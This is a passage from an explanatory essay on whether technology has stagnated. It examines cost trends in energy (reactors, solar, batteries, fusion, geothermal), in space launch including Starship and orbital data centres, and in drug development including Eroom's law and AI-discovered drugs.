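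Western Europe has had similar trouble. The French reactor at Flamanville first produced electricity 17 years after workers poured the first concrete. But earlier research that Eash-Gates and colleagues review found stable costs in Japan between 1980 and 2011, and savings in France when one firm built the same model several times. China and South Korea build faster than the global median, although outsiders have had little chance to verify their costs. Reactors do not have to become more expensive with experience, but the American record gives little reason to expect that building more will be enough to make them cheap.

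### From a cheap component to delivered power

Solar panels and battery packs leave the factory finished, but installing them is more like building a reactor, because it requires crews and permits and depends on local conditions. Stationary battery packs cost an average of $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of a complete, installed grid battery at about $140 per kilowatt-hour. The two surveys don't match exactly, but they suggest that even if packs were free, a grid battery would still cost about half as much as it does now.

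The cost of power from the same panels also varies widely by country. New solar plants delivered electricity for $35 per megawatt-hour in India and $36 in China, but for $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. In its survey, IRENA attributes the American and German figures to slow permits, grid connection bottlenecks, and the cost of everything other than the panels.

The interest rate affects the cost of solar power almost as much as the hardware does, because a solar plant needs no fuel and its owners pay nearly all of its costs upfront. The average plant in 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt and averaged 16 percent of its maximum output over the year, so each kilowatt produced about 1.4 megawatt-hours. Repaying that $667 over 25 years comes to $27 per megawatt-hour at 3 percent interest and $52 at 10 percent. IRENA finds that real financing costs range from about 3 percent in countries such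 as Australia to more than 10 percent in the riskiest economies. The installed cost of solar fell by about 6 percent in 2025, but more expensive financing and slightly lower output cancelled out the saving.

Connecting a power plant to the grid takes longer than building it. In the United States, a developer asks the grid operator to study how the new plant would affect the network, then waits behind earlier applicants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from this request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. By 2023, buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel long distances, were waiting two to four years for delivery. New transmission lines can take even longer. Developers proposed SunZia, a line to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona,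 in 2006 and began full construction in 2023.

Older technologies such as gas power also face queues. So many customers now want gas turbines, including data centres, that some models take five to seven years to arrive, and the cost of building a gas plant in the United States has roughly doubled to $2,400 per kilowatt. By comparison, developers can usually complete a combined solar, wind and battery plant within one or two years once they have permits and a grid connection.

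Solar power at $44 per megawatt-hour is also available only when the sun shines, and supplying it around the clock costs more. A project under development at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates will combine 5.2 gigawatts of panels with enough batteries to supply one gigawatt for 19 hours. It is meant to deliver a steady gigawatt for about $70 per megawatt-hour. Dardour and colleagues report that, at good sites, the cost of solar power available 95 percent of the time fell from over $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to between $54 and $82 in 2025. This is real progress on intermittency, the problem critics of solar raise most often. Solar with batteries works less well in cloudy northern winters, and the last 5 percent of hours is the hardest to cover.

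### Fusion, small reactors and enhanced geothermal

No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and the difficulty is getting more energy out than it takes to heat and confine the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory, fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1 percent of the energy it used. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, announced in 2024 that it would not begin research operations until 2034. Private companies have promised earlier dates. Helion signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Nobody has yet shown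 that either company's machine works at the scale required.

Small modular reactors use nuclear fission, which has generated electricity for about 70 years. They usually produce 300 megawatts or less, at most about a third of a large reactor's output. Developers want to make them in factories so that their cost falls as more are built, as it has for solar panels. A few exist. Russia has run two small reactors on a barge in the Arctic since 2020, and a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors entered commercial operation in 2023. In Canada, Ontario approved construction of the first of four 300-megawatt reactors in 2025. The four are estimated to cost C$20.9 billion in total, or more than C$17,000 per kilowatt, which is a high cost. An earlier American project, by NuScale and a group of Utah utilities, ended in 2023 after its expected power price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

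Building reactors in factories could address the problem Eash-Gates and colleagues found, because it moves work away from the crowded sites where productivity collapsed. However, the AP1000 already used large prefabricated sections, and they did not make up for the slow work at the American sites, where crews still had to weld, pipe, wire and inspect them. Small reactors will need to leave much less of that work for the site, and their makers will need enough orders to lower costs through experience. A handful of plants is too few to show whether either will happen.

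Conventional geothermal plants draw on natural underground reservoirs of hot water or steam, which few places have. The cost of their power rose by 53 percent between 2010 and 2025, to $89 per megawatt-hour. In enhanced geothermal systems, engineers create a reservoir by drilling into hot, dry rock, cracking it with pressurized water, and circulating more water through the cracks to bring up the heat. The methods come largely from the shale gas industry. Fervo Energy has run a plant of about 3.5 megawatts in Nevada since 2023 and is developing a 500-megawatt plant in Utah. Drilling is a large part of the cost, and Dardour and colleagues report that the cost of a well has fallen by more than half at some American projects. They also cite an International Energy Agency projection that the cost of next-generation geothermal could fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. The drilling results are better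 evidence than the projection. Companies can drill many similar wells in succession and adjust their methods each time, which reactor builders rarely get to do.

### Does flat energy use mean stagnation?

Hall is right that American energy use per person stopped growing. It peaked in the 1970s and is now about a fifth lower. Over the same period, output per person more than doubled after inflation, so each dollar of output now takes roughly a third as much energy as it did then.

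Part of the explanation is that the usual statistics count all the energy in fuel, including the heat that engines and power stations waste. Way and colleagues distinguish this from *useful energy*, the part that ends up as motion, light or warmth. Suppose a trip takes 20 kilowatt-hours at the wheels. A petrol car that turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion needs 80 kilowatt-hours of petrol, while an electric car that turns four-fifths of its charge into motion needs 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The electric car uses less than a third as much energy for the same trip.

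Another part of the explanation is that rich countries now import goods they once made, so the energy used to make them is consumed abroad. Carbon accounts give a rough measure of this effect. Counting the emissions from producing everything Americans consume, instead of those released in the United States, raises the country's total by only about a tenth. The difference is considerably larger for Britain. Moving industry abroad therefore explains some of the flat American line, but efficiency and the shift towards services explain more.

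Efficiency gains elsewhere do not fully refute Hall's argument, because they do not show that flying cars and other power-hungry machines would have failed anyway. If energy had become ten times cheaper, people would probably have found uses for much more of it. This was never tested, because fossil fuels did not become cheaper in the long run and nuclear power became more expensive. Cheap solar power may now begin to test it, at least in sunny places.

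### Which technologies have stalled

Solar panels and batteries have not stalled in any of the three senses, despite the 2026 price rise. Where solar power has slowed, as in the United States, the problem is deployment. Developers have working panels but are waiting for permits, transformers and grid connections.

Large reactors are harder to classify. Thiel treats nuclear power as a deployment problem, but in the United States and Western Europe costs rose first, and this explains much of why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Neither a deployment problem nor rising costs describes China as well, since construction has continued there. Conventional geothermal power has also become more expensive, partly because recent projects are in places where borrowing costs more.

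Fusion is the only one of these technologies that clearly does not work well enough yet. Even with a licence and unlimited money, nobody could switch on a fusion power plant this year. Small reactors and enhanced geothermal both work and are too new to have stalled, but so far only enhanced geothermal has become cheaper as more of it is built.

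## Progress in space technology

Launching satellites has also become much cheaper, but the price fell in two steep drops with a long gap between them. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) compares dozens of rockets by the cost of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, where the International Space Station and most satellites fly. In 2018 dollars, that cost fell from almost $900,000 for Vanguard, an American rocket of 1957, to $5,200 for the Saturn V ten years later. This improvement rate of 51 percent a year was faster than Moore's law. Progress then stopped, and rockets that first flew between 1970 and 2000 averaged $18,500 per kilogram.

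The second drop came from SpaceX, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, and its Falcon 9 rocket.

| Rocket | Year | 2018 dollars per kilogram | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturn V | 1967 | 5,200 | Cost per rocket, without development |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 61,700 | Lifetime cost of the programme, per flight |
| Falcon 9 | 2018 | 2,720 | List price |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | 1,410 | List price |
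| Falcon 9 | 2026 | about 2,500 | List price |
| Starship | 2026 | none published | – |

The two lowest figures from 2018 are too low. Jones takes the $90 million price of a Falcon Heavy launch with returning boosters and divides it by a load that the rocket can lift only if SpaceX discards the boosters. In 2018, Musk quoted $150 million for a launch that discards them, or about $2,350 per kilogram. Falcon 9 also carries less when its booster returns, about 17 tonnes instead of 22, so its real price in 2026 is closer to $3,300 per kilogram.

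The long-run trend in launch technology depends heavily on the starting point. Launch improved by about 8 percent a year between the Shuttle and the 2018 Falcon 9, a little faster than pharmaceuticals. If the Saturn V is the starting point instead, the rate falls to 1.3 percent a year, which is slower than the rate for candles.

### What customers pay and what SpaceX spends

Launch prices for customers have fallen little further since 2018. SpaceX has raised the list price of a Falcon 9 from $62 million to $74 million, New Space Economy reports, which is a slight cut after inflation. Few customers get the headline price per kilogram, because anyone who books a whole rocket also pays for its unused capacity, as Contrary Research points out. Launching a five-tonne satellite alone for $74 million costs $14,800 per kilogram. Small satellites can share a rocket, but in 2026 that costs $350,000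 for the first 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each additional kilogram.

SpaceX itself spends much less than its customers pay. Orbital Radar estimates that the company spends $15–30 million to launch its own satellites on a Falcon 9, or roughly $900 to $1,800 per kilogram for a 17-tonne payload. Outsiders have to guess because, as Live in the Future notes, SpaceX's accounts include the cost of these launches in the value of the satellites. If the estimate is about right, customers pay 2.5 to 5 times what a launch costs, and SpaceX has kept most of the savings from reusing its rockets. The newsletter Payload attributed an earlier rise in the shared-launch price partly to inflation and partly to SpaceX's pricing power.

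### How reuse lowers the cost

Falcon 9 was already cheap before SpaceX reused any of it. The company first landed a booster in December 2015 and first flew one again in 2017. Jones attributes the low price mainly to a simple design with nine identical booster engines, and to SpaceX making most parts itself. NASA's cost model predicted that developing the rocket under traditional contracts would cost $1,383 million, compared with an estimated $443 million for SpaceX.

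Reuse then lowered SpaceX's own costs. The booster holds nine of Falcon 9's ten engines and does most of the work in the first few minutes, then drops away and lands. SpaceX also recovers the nose cone that protects the satellites, but loses the upper stage every time. The booster has to save fuel for landing, which is why a returning Falcon 9 carries less. Ignoring the company's fixed costs for now, the cost of a launch is

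cost per launch = B/n + R(n − 1)/n + U

where B is the cost of building a booster, n is the number of times it flies, R is the cost of refurbishing it between flights, and U is everything used up each time, including the upper stage, fuel and launch crew. Suppose B is $40 million, R is $1 million and U is $15 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not SpaceX's accounts.

| Flights per booster | Booster and refurbishment | Total per launch | Load | Cost per kilogram |
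| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $40.0 million | $55.0 million | 22 tonnes | $2,500 |
| 10 | $4.9 million | $19.9 million | 17 tonnes | $1,170 |
| 20 | $2.95 million | $17.95 million | 17 tonnes | $1,060 |

Nearly all of the saving from reusing a booster comes in its first ten flights. After that, most of the cost is the upper stage and the launch itself, so flying the same booster more often hardly lowers the cost per flight.

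Fixed costs make the flight rate as important as reuse. If factories, launch pads and permanent staff cost $500 million a year, they add $50 million to the cost of each launch at ten launches a year, which is more than reuse saved. At 100 launches a year, they add only $5 million. Reusing boosters at a low flight rate also leaves the factory with almost nothing to build.

The Shuttle had both problems. NASA reused the winged orbiter, the Shuttle's most expensive part, but refurbishing it was costly, and launch operations needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants however rarely the Shuttle flew. It never flew more than nine times in a year. SpaceX solved the problem of demand by becoming its own largest customer. According to the newsletter longyield, 123 of its 165 launches in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. SpaceX reports in its share prospectus,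 *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that used rockets had made more than 540 of its roughly 650 launches by March 2026, and that it had reflown one booster 34 times.

### Starship in late 2026

Starship is a much larger rocket, and SpaceX intends to recover both of its stages. The company aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from the historical average, which on Jones's figure would mean $185 per kilogram or less. Musk's target is $10 to $100 per kilogram. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* explains that this target assumes a $90 million vehicle can fly 100 times. Construction would then cost $900,000 per flight, or $9 per kilogram with 100 tonnes on board, excluding fuel, refurbishment and staff. In 2016 Musk expected to reach $22 per kilogram by 2025.

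Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, although one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). On the next flight, the upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, spent 22.5 hours in space and returned to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the sea after a fuel-system alarm (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). SpaceX has caught three boosters of an earlier version and reflown two (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*), but has not yet recovered one of the current version.

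The November catch was a real advance, the first recovery of a Starship from orbit, but it does not yet show that Starship is cheap. SpaceX still has to find out how much work the heat shield needs between flights, and that work was expensive on the Shuttle. In *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), the satellite analyst Tim Farrar says that unless SpaceX can reuse the whole rocket, launches may cost only slightly less than on Falcon 9, even with 100 tonnes on board.

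### Why satellites gained more than astronauts

By March 2026 SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, roughly three-quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites, and Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers. SpaceX's Dragon capsules had carried 78 crew members over the previous six years.

One reason is that launch is a small part of what many missions cost. NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe now on its way to Jupiter, cost about $5 billion, including about $178 million for its Falcon Heavy launch. A free launch would have saved less than 4 percent. Launch is a larger share of the cost of Starlink satellites, because SpaceX builds thousands of similar ones and can replace any that fail. Cheap launch could eventually make probes cheaper too, by letting engineers use heavier, sturdier parts instead of spending so much to save weight. But they would have to redesign the probes first.

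Carrying people adds costs that a cheaper rocket does not remove. Jones finds that the cost of taking cargo to the space station fell only by a factor of about four after the Shuttle, from $105,800 to $25,000 per kilogram, because Falcon 9 must also lift a Dragon capsule. The $25,000 figure assumes a full load of six tonnes. An earlier calculation based on what one Dragon flight actually carried gave about $59,500 per kilogram.

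Cheaper launches solve only part of the problem of keeping a crew alive in space. Engineers developed systems that recycle air and water because every kilogram was so expensive to launch, but Jones argues that sending fresh supplies may now be cheaper and more reliable. Without recycling, four people on a 900-day trip to Mars and back would need 18 tonnes of food, water and oxygen, at 5 kilograms per person per day. Putting that into low orbit would cost about $1.1 billion at the Shuttle's price and $49 million at Falcon 9's. Sending it on to Mars would cost several times more, but supplies would no longer be the main obstacle. The harder problem is building equipment that works for two and a half years without deliveries from Earth. SpaceX could fly 15 Starship tests in under four years, but testing equipment on trips to Mars would be much slower because chances to leave come only every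 26 months.

Demand is also weak outside communications. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services brought in $11.4 billion in 2025 and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The company's launch and crew flight business brought in $4.1 billion and lost $657 million, after spending $3 billion on Starship. Space tourism and manufacturing in orbit have so far earned far less than Starlink.

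### The Moon and Mars

Both programmes are years behind their earlier schedules.

| Goal | Earlier schedule | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Artemis landing on the Moon | 2024 (set in 2019) | Early 2028 |
| Artemis III | Moon landing in 2027 | Docking test in Earth orbit, summer 2027 at best |
| First cargo Starships to Mars | 2022 (set in 2017) | Not launched |
| First people to leave for Mars | 2024 (set in 2017) | No firm date |

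Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II without landing. In February of that year, NASA changed Artemis III from a landing to a test in which a crew will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. According to The Space Review, neither lander could have been ready to carry people to the surface in 2027. NASA now plans the first landing for Artemis IV. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff in September that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario".

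A crewed Moon landing in early 2028 looks unlikely. Starship would first have to refuel in orbit from a series of tanker flights, and SpaceX has not yet transferred fuel between two Starships in space. Blue Origin's lander gives NASA a second option, but it has not yet docked with a crewed spacecraft either.

Artemis has also gained little from cheap launch. Its crews still leave Earth on the Space Launch System, a single-use NASA rocket. In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that each rocket costs $2.2 billion, or about $23,000 per kilogram it can put into low orbit. Adjusted for inflation, that is nearly four times the Saturn V's cost per kilogram.

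Musk moved SpaceX's first uncrewed Mars landings to the 2026 launch opportunity, then said in February 2026 that the company would concentrate on the Moon first. When the opportunity came late in the year, Starship had been to orbit only twice. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Musk's shares in SpaceX depend on a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people, but the company has done little so far that would help predict when one might exist. In early 2026, Congress stopped funding NASA's robotic project to bring back Martian rocks, after cost estimates had reached as much as $11 billion.

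### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX wants to create a new source of demand by putting AI computers in space. It expects to begin launching them "as early as 2028" and envisages potentially millions of satellites. SpaceX calculates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit, where the Sun shines almost constantly, produces more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground. The satellites would also avoid the queues for grid connections that delay data centres on Earth. The start-up Starcloud showed that the basic idea works by putting a single advanced AI chip in orbit in 2025 and running small language models on it.

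Critics often object that computers would overheat, because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it:

heat removed = εσAT⁴

Here A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvin, ε measures how well the surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. Ignoring heat from the Sun and Earth, a good radiator at 27°C sheds a total of about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides. One gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators, compared with roughly 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Cooling adds a lot of weight, but it doesn't make the idea impossible.

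Cost is a stronger objection. Musk assumes that each tonne of satellite could support 100 kilowatts of computing, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. On Earth, steady solar power at the $70 per megawatt-hour planned for Al Dhafra would cost about $3,000 per kilowatt over five years, a plausible working life for a satellite. Launch would have to cost less than about $300 per kilogram to be cheaper than buying that power, even if the satellite's panels and radiators cost nothing. A Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX at least three times that per kilogram. Google's researchers, who are planning their own test satellites, estimated in 2025 that launch costs would have to fall to around $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

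Electricity is also a small part of a data centre's cost. A large AI data centre costs upward of $35,000 per kilowatt, mostly for chips, so free power would lower the total by less than a tenth. The chips also break down, and they are harder to replace in orbit than on Earth. While training a model on 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Losing a satellite matters less when each one answers users' questions separately, which is mainly what SpaceX has in mind.

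Speed, the best remaining argument for orbit, is weaker than it sounds. One gigawatt of orbital data centres would weigh 10,000 tonnes on Musk's assumption and take 100 full Starship launches. By March 2026, SpaceX had put only about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total. On the ground, it brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days, inside an existing factory building. A few trial satellites by the end of the decade seem plausible, but competing with data centres on Earth would require Starship to come close to its cost target.

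### Where "stall" fits

Thiel's comparison of the Shuttle with the Saturn V was fair when he made it in 2011, because launch costs had stalled for about four decades. But it was already becoming outdated, since Falcon 9 had flown. Stagnation does not describe launch today, although a customer looking only at list prices since 2018 might think it does, and it describes satellites even less well.

Crewed exploration is the part that stalled, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The cause was a loss of funding rather than a lack of technology, since the Saturn V and its lander worked. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in the mid-1960s to less than half a percent, and no commercial customer took the government's place.

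## Progress in biomedicine

Unlike crewed spaceflight, medical research kept its funding. Drug companies spent more and more, and some of their tools improved faster than computer chips, yet the cost of finding a new medicine kept rising for about sixty years.

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome, is the best example of a biomedical tool that has improved quickly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked its cost at the laboratories it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces the data, in which the cost per human genome falls from $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. That is an improvement rate of 59 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for Moore's law.

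The cost of sequencing a human genome fell most steeply in 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes that these machines must read a genome 30 times, compared with 6 times for the older ones. The cost still fell by at least three-quarters within the year. The method depended on a previously sequenced human genome, which showed laboratories where each fragment belonged.

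Sequencing has improved more slowly since 2015. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, gives a price of $1,000 per genome in 2015 and about $200 in 2025. A competitor, Element Biosciences, offered a $100 genome in February 2026 (Human Progress, *San Diego Startup Goes Toe-to-Toe With Gene-Sequencing Giant Illumina*, 2026), and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised one for $60. Going from $1,000 to $60 in eleven years is an improvement rate of 26 percent, about a third of the rate before 2015.

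Manufacturers' prices for sequencing a genome usually cover little more than the chemicals, and NHGRI's figures leave out interpreting the results. Human Longevity (2026) sells clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599, ten times Ultima's figure. Sequencing itself has become much cheaper than the service around it, as happened with solar panels and batteries.

### Eroom's law

The standard account of the slow product is *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the investment analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues. They counted the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, approved each year and divided by the industry's research spending after inflation. As Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises the result, the number of new drugs per billion dollars had halved roughly every nine years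 since 1950. The paper named this trend *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law spelled backwards:

new drugs per billion dollars = N₀ × 2^(−t/9)

Here N₀ is the number in 1950 and t is the number of years since then. The formula implies that the number fell by about 8 percent a year, and so a hundredfold by 2010. Scannell uses the hundredfold figure in a later essay for the OECD, while other accounts put the fall at about 80-fold.

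Eroom's law is compatible with the finding by Singh and colleagues that pharmaceuticals improve by an estimated 7.1 percent a year. They estimated how fast the technology gets better, while Eroom's law describes the cost of finding the next drug. That cost can rise even as the technology improves, just as the price of oil can rise while drilling technology improves.

Research tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and his colleagues estimated that the number of drug-like molecules chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. They proposed four causes to explain what was cancelling out these gains.

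One obstacle to new medicines has been called the "better than the Beatles" problem. If old songs were free and nobody tired of them, a new song would succeed only by being better than the Beatles. Old medicines likewise keep working, and they become cheap when their patents expire. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* describes a current example in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The two older drugs for it have unpleasant side effects and limited benefits, but they are about to become cheaper, so they will be hard to displace.

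Good existing drugs also make trials larger, because a new drug may add only a small benefit. The number of patients needed in each group of a typical trial is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where s measures how much results vary between patients and d is the difference the trial has to detect. Halving that difference quadruples the number of patients.

The paper also lists cautious regulators among the causes. Scandals over harmful drugs lead to stricter rules, which regulators seldom relax. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work. But output per dollar was already falling in the 1950s, so stricter rules can't be the whole explanation.

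Another proposed cause was that companies added staff and projects with little evidence that either would produce more drugs. They did so because a successful drug can earn billions, especially if it reaches the market first. This explanation is hard to test because companies don't know in advance which research they could do without.

Scannell and his colleagues also thought that the industry put too much faith in basic biology and brute-force screening. Researchers once found many drugs by giving chemicals to animals or patients and watching what happened. Later they usually chose one protein, the drug's *target*, and tested huge numbers of molecules against it. Each test became much cheaper, but the method fails if the protein doesn't matter in the disease. David Swinney and Jason Anthony found in 2011 that, of 50 small-molecule drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 that worked in a new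 way, 28 came from the older approach and 17 from choosing a target first.

*When Quality Beats Quantity*, which Scannell wrote with James Bosley in 2016, gives this last argument a mathematical form. Suppose a laboratory test scores N molecules, and its scores have a correlation of r with how well the molecules work in patients. If the scores follow a bell curve and a company picks the top molecule, then on average

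quality of the chosen molecule = r × m(N)

where quality is in standard deviations above the average molecule, and m(N) is the highest score one would expect among N. For 1,000 molecules m is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is only 3.85. A test with a correlation of 0.4 therefore finds a molecule of quality 1.30 among 1,000 and 1.54 among 10,000. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while still testing only 1,000 gives 1.62. A slightly more realistic test is worth more than testing ten times as many molecules.

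This may also explain why progress slowed. Where laboratory tests predicted patients' results well, companies found good drugs and then had less reason to keep looking. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. Scannell and Bosley prefer this explanation to the "low-hanging fruit" one that Cowen gives for stagnation in general. They think the low-hanging fruit explanation risks being circular if the only evidence that the easy drugs are gone is that research has become less productive.

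### The trend since 2010

Eroom's law describes a long decline in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending. That decline stopped around 2010, though *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, still describes it as if it were continuing. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, found that output per dollar had begun to rise. The FDA's drug centre approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2025. Research spending also grew, but by less. If the decline had continued, output per dollar would have fallen by another two-thirds between 2010 and 2025.

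The recovery is small compared with the earlier loss, and counting approvals exaggerates it, because about half of recent new drugs are for rare diseases and each helps relatively few people. Rare diseases often have no good existing treatment, and regulators accept smaller trials for them, so two of the four proposed causes of the decline, competition from existing drugs and regulatory caution, are weakest there. If output recovered partly because companies moved to these diseases, those two causes probably did matter.

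Cheap sequencing seems to have helped too. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Sequencing has advanced quickly, but it improves the slower process of drug development only by helping researchers choose better targets, and companies still have to test every drug in people.

### From a molecule to an approved medicine

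*AI Meets IPF*, by the AI drug discovery company Insilico Medicine, says the industry usually takes 2.5 to 4 years to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for human trials. Safety tests in animals typically add about a year. Trials and regulatory review then take about ten more years, as the table shows. The table's times and success rates come from a study of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 by the trade group BIO, and its costs, in 2013 dollars, come from a study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues.

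| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Chance of moving on | Average cost per drug tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, often in healthy volunteers | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in a larger group | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| Review | Regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% | – |

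Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 7.9 percent, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter Phase 1 is approved. For each approval, companies therefore run about 12.7 Phase 1 programmes, 6.6 in Phase 2 and 1.9 in Phase 3, at a total cost of about $1.2 billion. Trials of the successful drug account for $339 million of this. The other 72 percent is spent on drugs that fail, close to the 75 percent that *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives for drug development as a whole.

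Estimates of the full cost of developing a drug, including early research and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, vary widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares a median of $985 million, from public data on 63 drugs, with DiMasi's average of about $2.8 billion, from the confidential records of ten large companies. The 63 drugs came mostly from small and mid-sized companies, which may run cheaper trials. Delay also adds to the cost. At the 10.5 percent yearly return that DiMasi and his colleagues assumed, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million.

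Biology sets a minimum length for some of these steps. Lung scarring progresses gradually, so researchers usually follow patients for a year to see whether a drug slows it. In October 2025, nerandomilast became the first new drug for pulmonary fibrosis in over a decade. In a trial of the drug, treatment continued until the last patient had received it for 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). The main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, lasted 18 months and found that the drug slowed decline by 27 percent. When a drug is meant to stop cancer from returning, researchers may have to wait years for enough relapses to compare the groups.

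Other delays come from how trials are organised. Cancer trials, for example, run 30 to 40 percent longer than others, partly because patients stay on treatment longer, but also because the designs are complicated and screening volunteers is slow. More money or better management could speed up the screening.

### What AI has changed so far

AI has so far had its clearest effect before clinical trials begin and in Phase 1. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88 percent. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. With so few molecules, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 74 percent.

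The difference between the phases makes sense because Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe in people, and software has become good at designing molecules that dissolve well and don't affect other proteins. Phase 2 tests whether the target matters in the disease, which is the weakness that Scannell and Bosley identified. Raising Phase 1 success from 52 to 88 percent would cut the $1.2 billion trial cost per approval by only 11 percent, while doubling Phase 2 success would cut it by 30 percent.

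Results since 2023 have been mixed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Later that year, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning.

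The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* how the company's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. It ranked a protein called TNIK first. To check the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up later, which does not show whether it can predict which drugs work.

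A second program then designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones, but the early versions dissolved poorly and the liver broke them down too quickly, so the team had to improve them. Getting from the target to a candidate for further testing took about 18 months. Chemists already had molecules that blocked TNIK, and earlier studies had linked the protein to processes that cause scarring. The AI's contributions were the choice of TNIK as a target for this disease and a new molecule to block it.

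After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, rentosertib was tested in a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, gives the main finding: the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

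The difference of about 119 millilitres would be impressive if confirmed, since current drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients. Combining the uncertainty in the two averages gives a 95 percent range of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference, so chance could explain it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Side effects included liver toxicity.

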